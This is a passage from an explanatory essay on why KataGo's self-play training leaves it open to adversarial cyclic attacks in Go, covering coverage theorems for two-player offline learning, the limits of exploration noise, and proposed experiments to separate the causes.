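| a₂ | missing from the data | 0.75 |

The optimal pair is a₁ and b₁ if the missing payoff is 0, and a₂ and b₂ if it is 1. The learner cannot work out which game it is playing from data about the other three combinations, however much it has. The same is true when the players take turns, as in Go.

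*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) contrasts this with the single-player case, in which data covering one optimal strategy is enough. In *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) show that two-player data can omit some departures from optimal play if it covers others that are nearly as effective against the opponent. In the worst case, it must still cover them all.

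In a cyclic trap, the adversary follows a strange plan while KataGo replies normally. KataGo's random openings and side branches produce few such games, because the openings make both sides play odd moves and the branches soon end. Positions from an adversary's games provide more examples.

The two-player theorems apply to Go only by analogy. They assume fixed data, whereas self-play keeps producing new games. They also describe what a learner needs in the worst case, and a network that generalizes well can need less. The theory explains why a program can be strong in its usual positions and have no guarantee of playing well in others, but it can't be used to predict which positions KataGo will misjudge.

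### Why enough training may not suffice

One objection is that noise gives every move some chance of being played, so enough self-play games would reach every position and expose every mistake.

In these programs, a move often still has no chance of being played after noise is added. AlphaGo Zero samples its moves only in the opening, and KataGo uses noise on only a quarter of turns and then prunes the visits to moves that look bad.

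Side positions include moves that the search would reject, but seldom many in a row. With about a billion turns and a branch on 2.5% of them, the 2019 run would have had about 25 million branches. Only (1/4)⁹ of these, or about 95, would have reached ten moves.

Even if a program had a real chance of choosing every move, it could take impractically long to reach a useful result. Kakade and Langford give the example of a row of positions with a goal at one end. At each step, two of the three available moves lead away from the goal and one leads towards it. With 50 positions, a program choosing at random takes about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal, and until then it has no result from which to learn which way to go.

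Training can also make important positions rarer. In a second example, a program initially spends 80% of its time in one position and 20% in another. As it learns to do better in the first, it stays there more often, and the second's share of its time falls as low as one in ten million. The program almost stops learning in the second position, and its results hardly improve for a very long time. In self-play, the prior of a neglected move can shrink in a similar way, which makes the positions after it rarer.

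Playing more games does not increase a rare position's share of the data, so a network with limited capacity may still use that capacity for other positions.

The objection holds for small enough games. Unverzagt's program reached nearly perfect play in tic-tac-toe, and Wu considers 8×8 Go tentatively solved, though without a strict proof. On the full board, KataGo's 2022 network had already trained for the equivalent of about 21,700 days on one graphics processor and was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. More training may eventually remove a weakness, but there is no sign that a practical amount would do so unless the training positions also change.

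### What more noise would cost

A program could explore more by sometimes playing a completely random legal move. If it did so on 1% of turns, 92% of 250-move games would contain at least one random move, compared with 22% if it did so on 0.1% of turns. Many of these moves would be blunders, which can distort the value targets of earlier positions.

SAI addresses the problem by discarding the positions before a blunder. If every random move counted as a blunder, a program that made random moves on 1% of turns would keep an average of only about 91 of the 250 positions in a game, so it would have to play nearly three times as many games to collect the same amount of data.

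A program that played a random legal move on 1% of its turns would make many isolated mistakes but carry out almost no long plans, because those need unusual moves that work together, and independent random choices rarely produce them. With 250 legal moves, the program would play a particular one at random on about one turn in 25,000. The chance of it playing ten particular moves in a row this way would be about 10⁻⁴⁴.

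Stronger noise at the root would damage the results less, but it wouldn't solve the problem either. Raising the noise's share of the prior from 25% to 50% would increase a typical favoured move's share from about 2.5% to 5%. In the earlier example of an 800-visit search, where such a move looks 0.5 worse than the leader, it would get about two visits instead of at most one. But half of the prior would then go to random moves in every such search.

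### Experiments that could separate the causes

Several of these causes may act together, and the attacks on KataGo changed too many things at once to measure each one. More controlled experiments could tell them apart:

| Experiment | What the result would indicate |
|---|---|
| Compare KataGo's errors on loops from its own games with its errors on loops from an adversary's games | Similar errors would point to rarity. Much larger errors in the adversary's games would point to distance from normal play. |
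| Train on the same cyclic positions with self-play results and with corrected results | A large advantage for the corrected results would point to wrong targets. |
| Train against one opponent and against many, with equal numbers of cyclic positions | An advantage for many opponents would point to the limits of a single opponent. |
| Train different network designs on the same varied loops, then test them on new kinds | A large difference between the designs would point to the network. |

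The first comparison should be fairly easy, because Wu released the training data from the 2019 run. Corrected results for the second are harder to produce. A longer search isn't always enough, since KataGo still chose the losing move in some cyclic positions after a billion visits. Human experts could label many of these positions, because the correct defence is usually simple.

The effect of the added variety also needs a direct test. Researchers could train two programs that differ only in whether they use KataGo's random openings, side positions and forks, and then spend the same amount of compute training an adversary against each. If the adversary needed much more training to beat the program with the added variety, the variety would have provided some protection, even if it did not prevent the attack.
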